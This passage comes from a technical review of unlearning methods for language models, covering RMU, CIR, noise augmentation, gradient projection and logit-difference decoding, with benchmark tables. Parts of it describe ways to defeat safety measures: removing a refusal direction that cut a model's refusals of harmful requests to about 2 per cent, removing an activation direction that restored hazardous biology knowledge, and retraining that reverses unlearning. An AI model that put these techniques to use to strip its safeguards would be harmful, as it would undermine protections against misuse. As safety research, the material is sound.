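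$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90 per cent of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variance. The theory treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the retraining text has the same dominant components as the forget text.

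Xiao and colleagues also reran CIR and combined it with their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from a layer's output before computing the forget loss. The table shows their results for cyber questions on Llama 3.1 8B. "MLP breaking" is the loss that Sondej and Yang used. The last column shows accuracy on held-out questions after retraining on other cyber facts.

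| Method | MMLU | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text | Cyber accuracy | Cyber accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.1 | – | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 20.7% | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 20.2% | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 0.6% | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 0.6% | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 13.2% | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 0.1% | 20.2 | 37.2 |
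| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 0.1% | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Xiao and colleagues stopped each method at its own limit, chosen to bring cyber accuracy close to chance, so the rows compare damage at roughly similar levels of forgetting. CIR prevented nearly all of the damage that RMU did to MMLU, which confirms its main benefit outside the original group. MCU alone did not protect MMLU. This makes sense if spillover depends largely on input activations, because CIR filters those and MCU acts on a layer's output.

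The table also shows that low damage doesn't make forgetting permanent. RMU with CIR barely affected MMLU, yet retraining brought cyber accuracy back from 28.0 to 50.5 per cent. In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues stopped unlearning with MLP breaking and CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.01 per cent. Retraining still raised cyber accuracy from 23.6 to 38.9 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forgetting always lasts if disruption stays below 0.1 per cent. The two studies measure disruption on different texts, so this is not a strict contradiction.

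A method can also make unlearning much harder to reverse while barely reducing the damage to general ability. On questions about the dates of historical events, adding CIR to RMU raised MMLU only from 56.8 to 57.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy after retraining from 64.3 to 37.4 per cent. Damage and reversibility often have the same cause, but reducing one doesn't guarantee an equal reduction in the other.

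Xiao and colleagues suggest another reason CIR's effect lasts. The loss used in later training may be nearly flat along the directions CIR leaves in the update, so retraining moves the weights back along them only slowly. This would explain why the forgetting lasts, whether or not those directions represent specific facts.

### Changing only some of the weights

If the information to be forgotten were stored in known weights, training could change only those weights. Many methods try to find them. The review in *SIMU* (2025) describes techniques that select whole layers, individual neurons or single weights, for example by tracing which parts of a network contribute to an answer or by comparing gradient sizes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) restricts the changes to feed-forward layers that appear to look up facts, on the hypothesis that later layers only extract what these layers have retrieved.

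In an ordinary model, nobody knows where a fact is stored, so it is hard to check whether such a method has found it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew the location. They trained OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. When a model trained on one group, only a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights could change, and the sets of weights for different groups did not overlap. The people to be forgotten came from three of the groups.

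Boglioni and colleagues then measured how well each unlearning method's changes identified the weights that had first learned the facts. They used AUROC again, this time for weights instead of tokens, so guessing scores 0.5. SimNPO scored 0.515 when used to remove email addresses from the one-billion-parameter model, and two methods designed to locate knowledge did no better. SimNPO still made the model forget the addresses well and only slightly reduced its general ability. Evidently, a method can suppress an answer without changing the specific weights that first learned it.

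AlphaEdit, one of the locating methods, is supposed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. When Boglioni and colleagues made its settings more aggressive, the model's knowledge of the people to be forgotten and the people to be retained weakened almost equally. The two groups' records have the same structure, much like the sentences about Paris and Madrid.

For comparison, they gave another method the true locations and let it change only those weights. Even with plain gradient ascent and a retain loss, the model forgot the email addresses, kept the retained people's details and stayed close to its original general ability. This method's unlearning was also the hardest to reverse for email addresses, although SimNPO did equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers. The main comparison didn't test the same loss on all the weights or on an equally large set of wrong ones, so we can't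 tell how much of the benefit came from knowing the locations rather than from changing fewer weights.

Developers have no map of which weights in a real model store which facts. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) and Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) found that targeting the weights identified by a locating technique did not cause editing or unlearning to succeed. Knowledge in an ordinary model may also be too spread out to locate. Boglioni and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

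## What happens when unlearned words appear in ordinary questions?

An unlearned model can keep its score on a general exam and still fail an easy question because one of the wrong answers contains a word from the forget set. This happens after training with losses that penalise tokens, such as NPO, and also with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which doesn't directly lower the probability of any token.

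RMU trains a model to give every token in a forget text the same meaningless internal representation. Li and colleagues draw a random vector $u$ of length 1, keep it fixed throughout the run, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \big\|h_t^{\theta} - c\,u\big\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \big\|h_t^{\theta} - h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\|^2\Big].$$

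$h_t^{\theta}$ is the representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's representation of the same token. The first term pulls the representations of forget tokens towards the target $c\,u$, and the second keeps those of retained tokens where they were. The pull is proportional to the distance from the target, so it fades to zero as a representation reaches it. RMU's forget loss therefore has a minimum, unlike that of gradient ascent.

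Li and colleagues tried layers from the third through the last and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. The coefficient $c$, which sets the length of the target vector, was 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for Yi. The retain weight $\alpha$ was 1,200 for Zephyr and 350 for Yi.

The target is random because its direction seemed not to matter. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in the direction from "You are an expert at bioterrorism" to "You are a novice at bioterrorism". Li and colleagues then found that it worked by making the activations longer, and that a random target of the same length did equally well. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that the push lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which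 leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They found RMU less effective in middle and later layers, and their Adaptive RMU adjusts the target to the length of the original activations.

### Every position gets pushed

RMU comes closer than gradient ascent to treating all tokens alike. Gradient ascent initially pushed "Lisbon" 24 times as hard as "in", whereas RMU's pull depends only on distance from the target. In a two-dimensional example, the target is (3.9, 5.2), and the model represents "Lisbon" as (2, −1) and "in" as (1, 1). Their distances from the target are about 6.5 and 5.1, so RMU pulls "in" nearly four fifths as hard as it pulls "Lisbon".

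Unlearning can affect ordinary words without ruining a model, though. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, and it did the least damage in Yüce and colleagues' tuned comparison.

The retain term probably protects "in", which occurs throughout the retained text. The model can satisfy both the forget and retain terms by learning to recognise forget texts from their distinctive words and reacting only to those words. The retain set, Wikitext, gives such words little protection. It is a collection of Wikipedia articles released in 2016, four years before the virus SARS-CoV-2 got its name. Li and colleagues also had biology texts available as a retain set, but found that RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets differed clearly in content.

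A disturbance at one word can then spread, because a language model's attention layers carry information from each word to later ones, including the position where the model chooses its answer. The first signs appeared in Li and colleagues' results. Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, about chance, and its accuracy on computer security fell from 65 to 45 per cent. These questions use much of the forget set's vocabulary, which could explain the drops, but the model may also have lost introductory virology itself, and the scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

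### Putting a forget word in a wrong answer

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget texts. They left out questions with "not" or "except", where it might have been the right answer. The original Zephyr generally did slightly better on the altered questions, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points, almost to chance. A variant that combines RMU with adversarial training did worse than chance in every category they tested.

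Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on more methods in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. In a question about the effects of a compressed facial nerve, for example, they replaced a wrong description of the symptoms with the virus name. The table gives Zephyr's accuracy, and the last column shows the effect of a remedy described below. KL and MSE are the retain losses, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

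| Method | MMLU | MMLU with a forget word | With a forget word, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO, KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO, MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO, KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO, MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO, KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO, MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

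One irrelevant word lowered the RMU model's score by 9.5 points. The six models trained with losses on token probabilities dropped by between 13 and 29 points, so penalising tokens made the drop larger, but other unlearning methods can cause it too.

RMU's loss here is much smaller than the 28 points Thaker and colleagues measured. Dang, Hoang and colleagues trained their own models and may have inserted a different word. Their main text gives the word as SARS-CoV-2, but their appendix gives it as SARS-CoV-19. Both groups found a large effect, but its size is therefore uncertain.

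Longer phrases from the forget texts lowered RMU's accuracy more, to 41.8 per cent with sixteen-word phrases compared with 52.7 per cent with two-word phrases. Among two-word phrases, those closest in meaning to their source document lowered accuracy the most, which suggests that topic words disrupt the model more than ordinary words do.

Even a perfect token selector might not prevent this harm, because the question itself contains the forget word, and the harm affects what the model predicts after reading it. Dang, Hoang and colleagues did not test a selective loss.

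### A hidden trigger, or noise?

Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden association that makes a model misbehave whenever a trigger appears in its input. In their account, the words to be forgotten become triggers because training links them to a disturbed internal representation, but the knowledge itself remains in the model.

One of their experiments strongly supports this. At each layer, they measured the average difference between the RMU model's activations and the original model's on hazardous biology questions, then removed that direction from the RMU model. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 28.0 to 64.0 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent before unlearning. Removing a direction found with cybersecurity text instead still raised biology accuracy to 61.2 per cent.

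Their mathematical argument uses a simpler picture, in which a forget word adds random noise to the model's representation of a question:

$$h^{\text{altered}} = h + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I).$$

If the noise is small, the resulting change in the model's output is approximately

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta\, J^{\top} J),$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the representation. In one dimension, suppose the right answer's lead over its rival changes by 3 for each unit of change in the representation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 then shifts the lead by 1.5 on average (as a standard deviation), which is enough to overturn a lead of 1 about a quarter of the time.

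If this is right, a larger $c$ should increase the disturbance and make the model more fragile. With the layer fixed at 7, accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as $c$ rose. Deeper layers need a larger $c$ for effective unlearning, so the result favours unlearning at early layers.

However, the noise assumption doesn't fit well with the backdoor account. If forget words trigger a trained response, the disturbance should point towards $c\,u$ instead of scattering evenly around zero. To support the assumption, Dang, Hoang and colleagues plot the disturbances along their first two principal components, and the points form roughly Gaussian clouds centred near zero. But standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, so it would centre even a one-sided disturbance on zero.

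### Training with noise

The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes only the retain loss. This loss normally trains the model to match the original model's representations or predictions on retained text. Random Noise Augmentation adds a small random vector to the original model's activations at one layer and trains the model to match the results instead. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to disturbances of about that size.

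The remedy helped every method in the table, by 3 points for NPO with MSE and by 31 for DPO with MSE. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, were much less reliable.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues also calculate the probability that, after noise training, the forget word no longer raises the loss:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right].$$

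Here $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise, and $r$ is the size of the loss gradient with the forget word divided by its size without it. If $\nu$ equals $\eta$ and $r$ is 1, the probability is 35 per cent. However, the variances in the paper's proof imply $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ instead of $1+r$, which would make the probability 30 per cent.

Under both formulas, more noise raises the probability, but never above one half. This is a weak guarantee, because enough random noise would make the loss equally likely to rise or fall regardless of what the model had learned. The measured accuracies are better evidence that the remedy works.

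Training with noise also has drawbacks. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 28.2 to 29.8 per cent with RMU and from 25.9 to 29.2 per cent with DPO and MSE. Models trained with noise relearned hazardous knowledge faster when fine-tuned on forget texts, and generally recovered more of it even after fine-tuning on Wikitext. Too much noise lowered accuracy on the altered questions again.

The benefit of noise training also depends on what appears in the question. When phrases of two to sixteen words were inserted, noise training raised the accuracy of DPO with MSE by 20 to 30 points, but RMU's accuracy fell slightly.

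### What separate tests miss

Standard benchmarks don't detect these failures because they test forgotten and retained material in separate questions. A method can therefore score well by blocking the questions about forgotten material. Thaker and colleagues showed this with a filter for TOFU that blocks the response whenever the name of an author to be forgotten appears in the question or the answer. On the 20-author task, it blocked 99.7 per cent of the questions about those authors and none of the retained questions, although the underlying model had forgotten nothing.

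A subtler case occurs in ECO, a method that trains a classifier to detect forget questions and then distorts the model's input. On WMDP, the classifier relied on the word "college", which the testing software adds to the introduction of many MMLU questions. Without the introduction, its accuracy fell to 37 per cent.

Thaker and colleagues also put two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A model retrained without the forgotten author invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained with a variant of DPO refused to answer either. Across the whole test, both DPO and ECO did much worse on retained questions when these were paired with a question about a forgotten author. Gradient ascent did worse than they did on retained questions asked alone, but pairing hardly changed its answers, an advantage that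 the usual scores did not show.

Thaker and colleagues found that 82 per cent of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list used separate forget and retain tests. The practice has continued, and both *UnlearningSoup* and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) report separate accuracy scores for WMDP and MMLU. Dang, Hoang and colleagues partly address this separation with an altered MMLU and a version of MUSE that puts questions about forgotten articles before a question about a retained one. Yüce and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of question, but only to check whether the forgotten facts came back.

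### The direction of the push

The direction that seemed irrelevant to forgetting also affects other behaviour. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (January 2026, revised November 2026) replaced RMU's random target with directions that represent a concept. To find the direction for truthfulness, for example, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations. Unlearning then moved each forget representation from its original position along that direction. The forget texts were still about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the retain set was Wikitext, as before.

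| Model and behaviour | Before | Random direction | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, truthfulness on a multiple-choice test | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 |
| Zephyr, negative film reviews labelled negative | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Zephyr, capital named when the prompt gives only a country | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Zephyr, harmless requests refused | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

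Some of the gain in truthfulness may come from overlap, since the researchers used half of the same benchmark's questions to find the direction. The other changes are probably too large for overlap to explain.

These side effects appeared even on film reviews and everyday requests, which have nothing to do with viruses or hacking, so they don't need a forget word to trigger them. This is plausible because the updated weights process all text, and different topics share many of their main directions of variation. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The Llama model that refused every harmless request still had an MMLU accuracy of 62.5 per cent, down from 63.8.

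The opposite operation is more dangerous. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the representations of forget texts, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent. Its accuracy on hazardous questions also fell, from 58.7 to 38.4 per cent, which on its own would look like an improvement in safety.

A random target is less likely to change a particular behaviour, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound on how closely a random direction aligns with a given concept. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Zephyr's representations, the bound gives at least a 98.8 per cent chance that the cosine between them is below 0.05. The bound assumes that every direction is equally likely, but RMU's original recipe draws each entry of $u$ between 0 and 1,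 so all its targets lie in the same small region, and any two have a cosine of about 0.75.

Even unlearning with a random target can harm a model's performance on tasks unrelated to the forget set. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B labelled every positive film review as either positive or negative. Afterwards, it gave neither label to 93.2 per cent of them.

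## Can the damage be prevented with retained text, or by avoiding negative gradients?

Training on retained text alongside the forget set usually limits the damage, but it protects some knowledge much better than the rest. The two usual retain losses also work differently. Cross-entropy pushes the model towards the token that comes next in the retained text, while the KL penalty pulls its predictions back towards those it made before unlearning. With respect to the logit of token $i$, the gradients are

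$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - p_i^{\text{ref}},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i = y]$ is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others, and $p_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability.

Suppose a retained biography continues "grew up in" with "Porto". The original model gave "Porto" a probability of 70 per cent, and unlearning has lowered it to 50. Cross-entropy pushes the logit of "Porto" up with a strength of 0.5 and keeps pushing after the probability passes 70 per cent. The KL push has a strength of 0.2 and falls to zero at 70 per cent. KL therefore keeps the model closer to the original, including in how it divides probability among words that aren't in the text. Cross-entropy resists damage more strongly, but it can overtrain the model on a small retain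 set.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried both losses with the same weight. It used a Llama 2 model for TOFU and a Mistral model for Harry Potter excerpts, with 400 paragraphs of web text as the Harry Potter retain set. The table shows TOFU utility and, for Harry Potter, average accuracy on six general tests.

| Method | Utility, 10 authors | Utility, 20 authors | Accuracy, Harry Potter |
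|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | 0.62 | 66.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.37 | 0.00 | 35.6 |
| Gradient ascent, cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.17 | 58.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 0.35 | 0.05 | 55.4 |
| NPO alone | 0.19 | 0.26 | 54.7 |
| NPO, cross-entropy | 0.44 | 0.53 | 61.8 |
| NPO, KL | 0.48 | 0.32 | 61.1 |

On TOFU, cross-entropy did better with 20 authors and KL did slightly better with 10. The two were close on Harry Potter. Ji and colleagues report each method's TOFU results at the pass with its highest forget quality, so the methods had trained for different lengths of time. Which loss is used seems to matter less than using one at all, and neither prevented substantial damage.

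### What the retained text covers

The same retain loss can work well on one forget set and badly on another. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues tested NPO, a method whose gradient shrinks as the target text becomes unlikely. They ran it on both halves of MUSE, with and without cross-entropy on retained text, and scored how well each model answered questions.

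| Model | News, retained | News, forget set | Books, retained | Books, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.6 | 63.7 | 69.4 | 45.9 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 55.3 | 31.7 | 69.0 | 30.1 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 42.4 | 45.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 45.8 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 1.6 |

On News, the retain loss raised retained knowledge from 0 to 42.4, more than three quarters of the original score. It also left the model with more knowledge of the forget articles than a retrained model would have, so some of the recovery came from weaker unlearning. On Books, adding the retain loss recovered only 10.6 of the original 69.4.

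One likely reason is the choice of retained text. News splits BBC articles into separate sets, whereas *EvoMU* (2026) describes the retain set for Books as fan-wiki pages about Harry Potter. These pages state many of the same facts as the novels, which is presumably why a model retrained without the novels still scores 30.1 on questions about them. To bring that score down to zero, unlearning has to suppress facts in the retained pages, so the two losses conflict. But collapse isn't inevitable, since SimNPO kept 52.7. News and Books also use different base models, which may explain part of the gap.

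Knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover has the opposite problem, because no term in the loss protects it. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model trained to forget Isaac Newton using gradient ascent and a KL term. The retained documents covered Aristotle but not the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton. After five passes, the model could still give Aristotle's birthplace, but it could no longer give Hinton's. After ten passes, it answered the questions about all three men by repeating "Christmas", a word taken from Newton's date of birth.

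Adding a third author to the two-author example shows why. Suppose one layer represents Odile Marrek's home town as (3, 1, 0, 0), a retained author's as (3, 0, 1, 0), and the third author's, which appears in neither the forget text nor the retained text, as (3, 0, 0, 1). Gradient steps can only add multiples of the activations that occur in training to the layer's weights. If training on the forget text alone lowers the layer's output for Marrek by 1, it also lowers the output for each of the other two by 0.9. To lower Marrek's output by 1 while keeping the retained author's unchanged, training has to subtract 10/19 of Marrek's activations and add 9/19 of the retained author's. The third author's output still falls by 9/19, or 0.47, which is about half the drop without retained text.

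More retained text would help if it covered more of what the model knows, but a language model knows far more than any practical retain set can cover. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* that suitable retained text is often hard to obtain. A preservation loss on the ordinary words of the forget texts needs no extra data, but it also protects only the words it trains on.

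### When the forget and retain sets depend on each other

Statistical dependence between the two sets can make gradient ascent move a model away from the result of retraining. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, begin with a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on test examples, because it has seen neither and both come from the same population. For a forget set of size $|F|$,

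$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a retrained classifier gets 90 per cent of test examples right, it should also get about 90 per cent of the forget set right. With 1,000 forget examples, the chance that the two figures differ by 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3 per cent. An unlearning method that drives accuracy on the forget set far below 90 per cent therefore fails to match the retrained classifier, and is likely to lower test accuracy too.

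Unlearning requests are rarely random, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also study a forget set that shares only some features with the retained data. They use a simplified logistic regression in which every example with a given feature supports the same label. In this model, the weight $w$ on the feature satisfies

$$w\,e^{w} = s/\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. For ordinary training, $s$ is the share of training examples that have the feature. For descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set, it is the retained share minus the forget share.

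Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are to be forgotten, the feature occurs in 90 of the 900 retained examples and 5 of the 100 others, and $\lambda$ is 0.01:

| Training | $s$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 examples | 0.095 | 1.71 |
| The 900 retained examples | 0.100 | 1.75 |
| Descent and ascent | 0.050 | 1.33 |

Retraining would raise the weight slightly, because the feature is more common in the retained data, but combining descent on the retained data with ascent on the forget data lowers it. Every step towards the combined solution moves the model away from the retrained one, so stopping early doesn't help, and leaving the model unchanged would be better.

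Retraining and ascent both lower the weight of a feature that is more common in the forget set, such as a link between Odile Marrek and Lisbon. The harmful case is closer to ordinary English, which appears in both sets. The result therefore supports part of the popular explanation of collapse, though for a linear model rather than a language model.

Later training on retained data may not repair the damage. In a toy network with two weights, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues remove 2 of 14 training points. Retraining on the remaining 12 keeps a boundary that classifies 11 of them correctly. Combining gradient descent on the retained points with ascent on the removed ones instead pushes the network towards a boundary that gets only 10 right, and it can stay stuck there even after further training.

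Their experiments on image classifiers compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones and found that most unlearning runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some gradient ascent runs appeared to make the model forget ten random images without harm, but only with a learning rate and stopping point that the experimenters could choose after seeing the results. For another forget set, which held 0.2 per cent of the data, some runs that used retained data succeeded with about a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining.

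*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) writes the usual objective so that a forget weight of zero gives retraining and any positive weight adds gradient ascent on the forget set. Ascent is thus a shortcut for full retraining on retained data, which would remove the forget set's influence. But a short round of fine-tuning on that data would leave most of this influence in an already trained model.

### Removing the part of the update that conflicts

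If the forget and retain gradients oppose each other, training can cancel the opposing part before it changes the weights. PCGrad, a method first developed for models that learn several tasks, does this by projection. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ that of the retain loss. When their dot product is negative, PCGrad replaces the forget gradient with

$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

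Suppose a model has two weights, with a retain gradient of (2, 1) and a forget gradient of (−2, 3). Their dot product is −1, so a forgetting step alone would raise the retain loss. The squared length of the retain gradient is 5, so PCGrad adds a fifth of the retain gradient, (0.4, 0.2), to the forget gradient and gets (−1.6, 3.2). This result is at right angles to the retain gradient, so a small step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged. Training then adds the retain gradient, which lowers that loss.

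Xiao, Li and colleagues (*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, 2026) adapt PCGrad to unlearning and propose a stricter rule called SAGO. They treat retention as the main task and allow forgetting only where it does no harm. For each weight, SAGO compares the signs of the retain and forget gradients. It uses only the retain gradient if the signs differ and only the forget gradient if they agree. In the example, the signs differ for the first weight and agree for the second, so SAGO's combined gradient is (2, 3).

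The next table shows how fast each rule would lower the two losses in this example, per unit of a very small step:

| Rule | Combined gradient | Fall in retain loss | Fall in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 4) | 4 | 12 |
| PCGrad | (0.4, 4.2) | 5 | 11.8 |
| SAGO | (2, 3) | 7 | 5 |

PCGrad gives up little forgetting here, whereas SAGO gives up more than half to retain more. SAGO's update is not always better aligned with the retain gradient than PCGrad's, although Xiao, Li and colleagues say they prove that it is when both tasks have equal weight. If the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the forget gradient is (−0.1, 0.05), the cosine with the retain gradient is 0.997 for PCGrad and only 0.74 for SAGO, because SAGO discards the retain gradient in each coordinate where the two gradients have the same sign. In their measurements on cyber questions, however, SAGO had the higher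 average cosine, 0.57 compared with 0.52.

They tested both rules on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, and on RWKU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had to forget 50 famous people at once. "Neighbour" scores cover related facts about those people that the model should keep. All methods below the first row use cross-entropy on retained text.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | RWKU, forget | RWKU, neighbour |
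|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Gradient ascent, PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Gradient ascent, SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| SimNPO, PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

On biology, projection restored almost 30 points of MMLU, and SAGO added about one more. The losses and the retained text stayed the same, so the conflict between the gradients must have caused much of the damage. The penalty still applied to every token in the forget texts, so a method can prevent most of this damage without selecting tokens. The gain is smaller when the plain sum does less damage. On cyber questions, gradient ascent with retained text already kept 55.6 of the 59.8 points, which left only about four to recover.

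The neighbour scores on RWKU improved less, and the best method still lost a third of the original score. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia passages about 50 other people, so its gradient is a poor guide to conflicts with facts that those passages don't mention. Projection has the same gaps as the retain set, and its guarantee holds only for small steps. CIR, which filters shared directions out of a model's representations, doesn't depend on a retain set because it finds those directions in the forget texts.

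Projecting each block of weights separately worked slightly better than projecting the whole model at once. For gradient ascent on biology, the MMLU scores were 53.0 and 51.0 respectively. Both rules need more memory and computation than ordinary training because they keep the two gradients separate.

### Training a small model to remember

Unlearning doesn't have to lower the probability of the forget texts by gradient ascent at all. Ji and colleagues train a small assistant model to remember the forget set and then subtract its logits from those of the original model. Their method, Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), computes

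$$z^{\text{unlearned}} = z^{\text{original}} - \alpha\, z^{\text{assistant}}.$$

In the four-token example, the original logits are 3 for "Lisbon", 1 each for "Porto" and "Madrid", and 0 for "the". An assistant that has learned Odile Marrek's biography might give "Lisbon" a logit of 4 and the others 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the logit of "Lisbon" falls to 1, and the three cities get about 30 per cent each. On a question about somebody else, the assistant should give every token the same logit, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

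Both of the assistant's training losses have a minimum. The first is the ordinary training loss on the forget texts, and the second pushes the assistant's predictions on retained text towards an even spread over all tokens. Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers and trained fewer than 20 million added weights. Training took less than a third as long as with NPO.

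When the model had to forget 20 TOFU authors, ULD kept utility at 0.62 and reached a forget quality of 0.48, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for NPO with cross-entropy. On the Harry Potter task, ULD lowered accuracy on general tests by less than 0.1 points. However, the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones on retained questions fell from 98.2 to 85.9 with ULD, so it did cause some harm that the utility score did not reflect.

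Subtracting an assistant's logits does not by itself prevent the damage. In a similar method that trained the assistant using gradient ascent with a KL term on the combined output, utility on the 20-author task fell to 0.04. ULD also depends on extra training text. Forget quality fell from 0.52 to about 10⁻⁹ without paraphrases of the forget texts, and utility fell from 0.62 to 0.55 without deliberately false versions of those texts.

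Later methods use the same principle with two small models, one that has learned the forget set and one that hasn't. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, add the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

$$\hat z = z^{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{without}} - z^{\text{with}}).$$

Anything the two small models share, including grammar, cancels out. The method clearly beat earlier ones on TOFU and was slightly ahead on questions about MUSE's news articles, but less effective at preventing verbatim recitation. *UCD* (2025), which also contrasts two models, came close to a retrained model on MUSE News.

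If the large model has $N$ parameters and each small one has $n$, the small models increase the computation for every answer by a fraction of about $2n/N$. Two small models of one billion parameters each would add 25 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one. To avoid this extra computation, Merchant and Levy also trained the large model to imitate the combined output on the forget set. The resulting single model kept most of the advantage, and it leaked no more than a retrained model in a test that samples many answers to each question. This kind of training has a definite target distribution, so it needs no gradient ascent. *Unilogit* (2025) trains a model towards an altered version of its own predictions and reports a better trade-off than NPO on MUSE News.

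Without that last step, the original weights remain unchanged. This may be acceptable for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, but anyone who downloads an open model could leave out the assistant. ULD's assistant also holds the unwanted material in concentrated form. The two-model methods need a model that has never learned the forget set, and *UCD* points out that for the Harry Potter books this would mean pretraining a version of Llama 2 from scratch.

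### Mixing in normal answers

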